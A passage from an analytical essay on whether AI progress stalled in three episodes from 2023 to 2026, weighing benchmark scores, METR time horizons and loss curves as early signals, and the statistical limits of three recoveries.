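The most careful response at the time was *Is AI progress slowing down?*, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor published in December 2024. They accepted that companies had trained larger models and not released them, but suggested that the training runs might have had technical faults, the models might have been too unimpressive to sell, or developers might have been spending longer on improving them. They wrote that nobody could conclude that scaling was over without evidence that companies had tried many new ideas and failed. That caution looks right, since OpenAI's loss began to fall quickly fourteen months later.

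They also argued that people should stop deferring to industry insiders, whose private knowledge puts them at most a few months ahead. The estimate was good, because o3 reached the public about four months after its announcement. A lead of a few months matters little in a three-year forecast, but it was decisive in November 2024, when the dispute was about whether progress had already stopped. Altman was correct that "there is no wall", although he had a personal interest in saying so.

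In the essay, Narayanan and his colleagues predicted rapid but uneven gains from reasoning models. They noted that o1 had improved greatly on mathematics, physics and law-school admission tests, less on biology, and hardly at all on English. They also warned about using more computation to generate answers until a checking program accepts one. In some realistic coding tests, results got worse after about ten attempts because the checker was imperfect.

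Suppose a model gets a problem right in 10% of attempts, and the checker accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 100 right answers and 45 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right 69% of the time, however many attempts the model makes. On a harder problem that the model gets right in 1% of attempts, an accepted answer is right only 17% of the time. Extra attempts mostly add accepted answers to the hard problems, and most of those answers are wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than no answer, further attempts eventually make the system less useful.

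The essay was more cautious about the longer run. It noted that reinforcement learning had mastered Atari games about a decade earlier and that researchers had hoped it would lead to general intelligence, but it failed to spread beyond narrow domains. The essay described signs of the same limits in 2024. For example, on a test in which AI agents reproduce published research, the best agent scored 38% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only 24% with o1-mini, a reasoning model, so reasoning models seemed poor at working as agents. The essay called this relatively easy to fix, and METR's later time horizons suggest that developers have since fixed it. It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning will succeed at work that no program can check.

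### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, calling it "a significant leap in intelligence over all our previous models" in *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), but many reviewers saw no leap. Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, asked whether current AI was about as good as it would be for a while. Wilkins, in *Scientists Are Getting Seriously Worried That We’ve Already Hit Peak AI*, wrote that progress was slowing to a crawl and cited Marcus in support.

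Whether GPT-5 was a leap depended on the model people compared it with. It scored 23.8 points above GPT-4 on the ECI, but only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. About 90% of the gain since GPT-4 had already reached customers in other products. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* made this argument at the time, criticizing comparisons of GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. If OpenAI had released nothing between GPT-4 and GPT-5, customers would have seen a jump at least as large as the one from InstructGPT to GPT-4.

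GPT-5 also switched automatically between answering quickly and thinking for longer, so two customers could get very different impressions of it. Scores for two later models suggest how large the difference can be. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 on the ECI, while GPT-5.5 Instant, a version built for quick replies, scored 143.6.

This time, a good measure was available while people were still arguing. METR published GPT-5's time horizon in August 2025, and it was on or above the earlier trend. Later estimates given by Understanding AI show the horizon rising from 40 minutes for o1 to three hours for GPT-5 in less than eight months, which means it doubled about every three and a half months.

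The ECI did not exist yet, but it would have been less reassuring. GPT-5 landed slightly below the straight line through the previous year's records, and in October GPT-5 Pro fell far enough below it to set off the two-sigma alarm. The strongest statistical evidence for a slowdown therefore appeared two months after the headlines. Six weeks after GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro narrowed the gap.

Newport based his argument on pretraining. He explained that GPT-3 and GPT-4 owed their breakthroughs to larger models and more text, and that companies later found this approach brought smaller gains. OpenAI's loss figures, published in November 2026, largely support him about the company's main models up to that point. The mistake, as in 2024, was to treat one source of progress as the only one. Still, nobody in August 2025 could rule out that gains from reinforcement learning were about to shrink too,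 and Ord's calculations that autumn gave good reasons to think they might.

The gains had not shrunk by the end of the year. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 155.1 in December. In January 2026, Willison wrote that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, because small improvements had suddenly made many harder programming problems solvable. Users may therefore overlook real gains until a model becomes reliable enough for a new kind of job, and then mistake an ordinary gain for a revolution.

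### How long each sign would have taken

The table shows how many months passed from the start of each episode until a sign pointed to a pause rather than a plateau. The first episode starts with GPT-4's release, the second with The Information's report and the third with GPT-5's release. The counts use release dates, although some measurements came much later.

| Sign | After GPT-4 (March 2023) | Scaling wall (November 2024) | After GPT-5 (August 2025) |
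|---|---|---|---|
| ECI record clear of the margin of error | 18 (o1-mini) | 1 (o1) | 3 (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Time horizon at least four times as long | 21 (o1) | 9 (GPT-5) | 6 (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| A new training method raises scores without a better base model | 18 (o1-preview) | Already visible | Already visible |
| Loss of OpenAI's main models falls quickly | 35 | 15 | 6 |
| Productivity statistics | Never | Never | Never |

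The first row requires the new model's whole margin of error to lie above the old record's. The fourfold rule in the second row allows for each horizon being off by a factor of two. Both rules are strict. METR notes that errors partly cancel between models, so a careful analyst could have been fairly confident sooner.

The third sign would have helped most in late 2024. o1-preview was already on sale and had roughly the same base as GPT-4o, so anyone could see that companies had a second way to improve their models and had only begun to use it. That made a plateau in pretraining a poor reason to expect a plateau in capability, though it did not guarantee further progress.

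Loss would have been the slowest sign, and for a while a misleading one, because the loss of OpenAI's main models stayed almost flat while the ECI frontier rose by more than 25 points. Outsiders also couldn't see the loss curve until November 2026.

None of the signs on the list would have shown in less than a year and a half whether the slowdown in the first episode was real. For most of that time, the best publicly available models had stopped improving, and nobody outside the companies knew whether progress would resume. Someone making a decision in early 2024 could still have planned for both outcomes, for example by signing a one-year contract for an AI product instead of a five-year one.

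### Why three recoveries prove little

All three episodes ended in renewed growth, but three cases are too few to justify dismissing the next alarm. If each pause independently had a 63% chance of becoming a plateau, all three would still end in renewed growth about one time in twenty. So we can't rule out, at the usual 95% level, that most pauses become plateaus.

The three cases aren't independent either. Reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning did much to end all of them, so the recoveries may reflect something closer to one lucky discovery than to three. All three cases also occurred while spending, chips and research staff were growing quickly. A pause that began while those were shrinking would be more like the AI winters, when British researchers waited about ten years for large-scale funding to return.

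These episodes are also a biased sample. People remember them as false alarms because growth resumed, and a list of alarms drawn up during a boom will contain few that came true. Mullany's review of the hype cycle avoided this bias by starting from every technology on the old charts, including those that had disappeared. A fair test of plateau claims would do the same across many AI methods. It would have to count expert systems, which never returned to the frontier, as well as reinforcement learning, which took about a decade to return.
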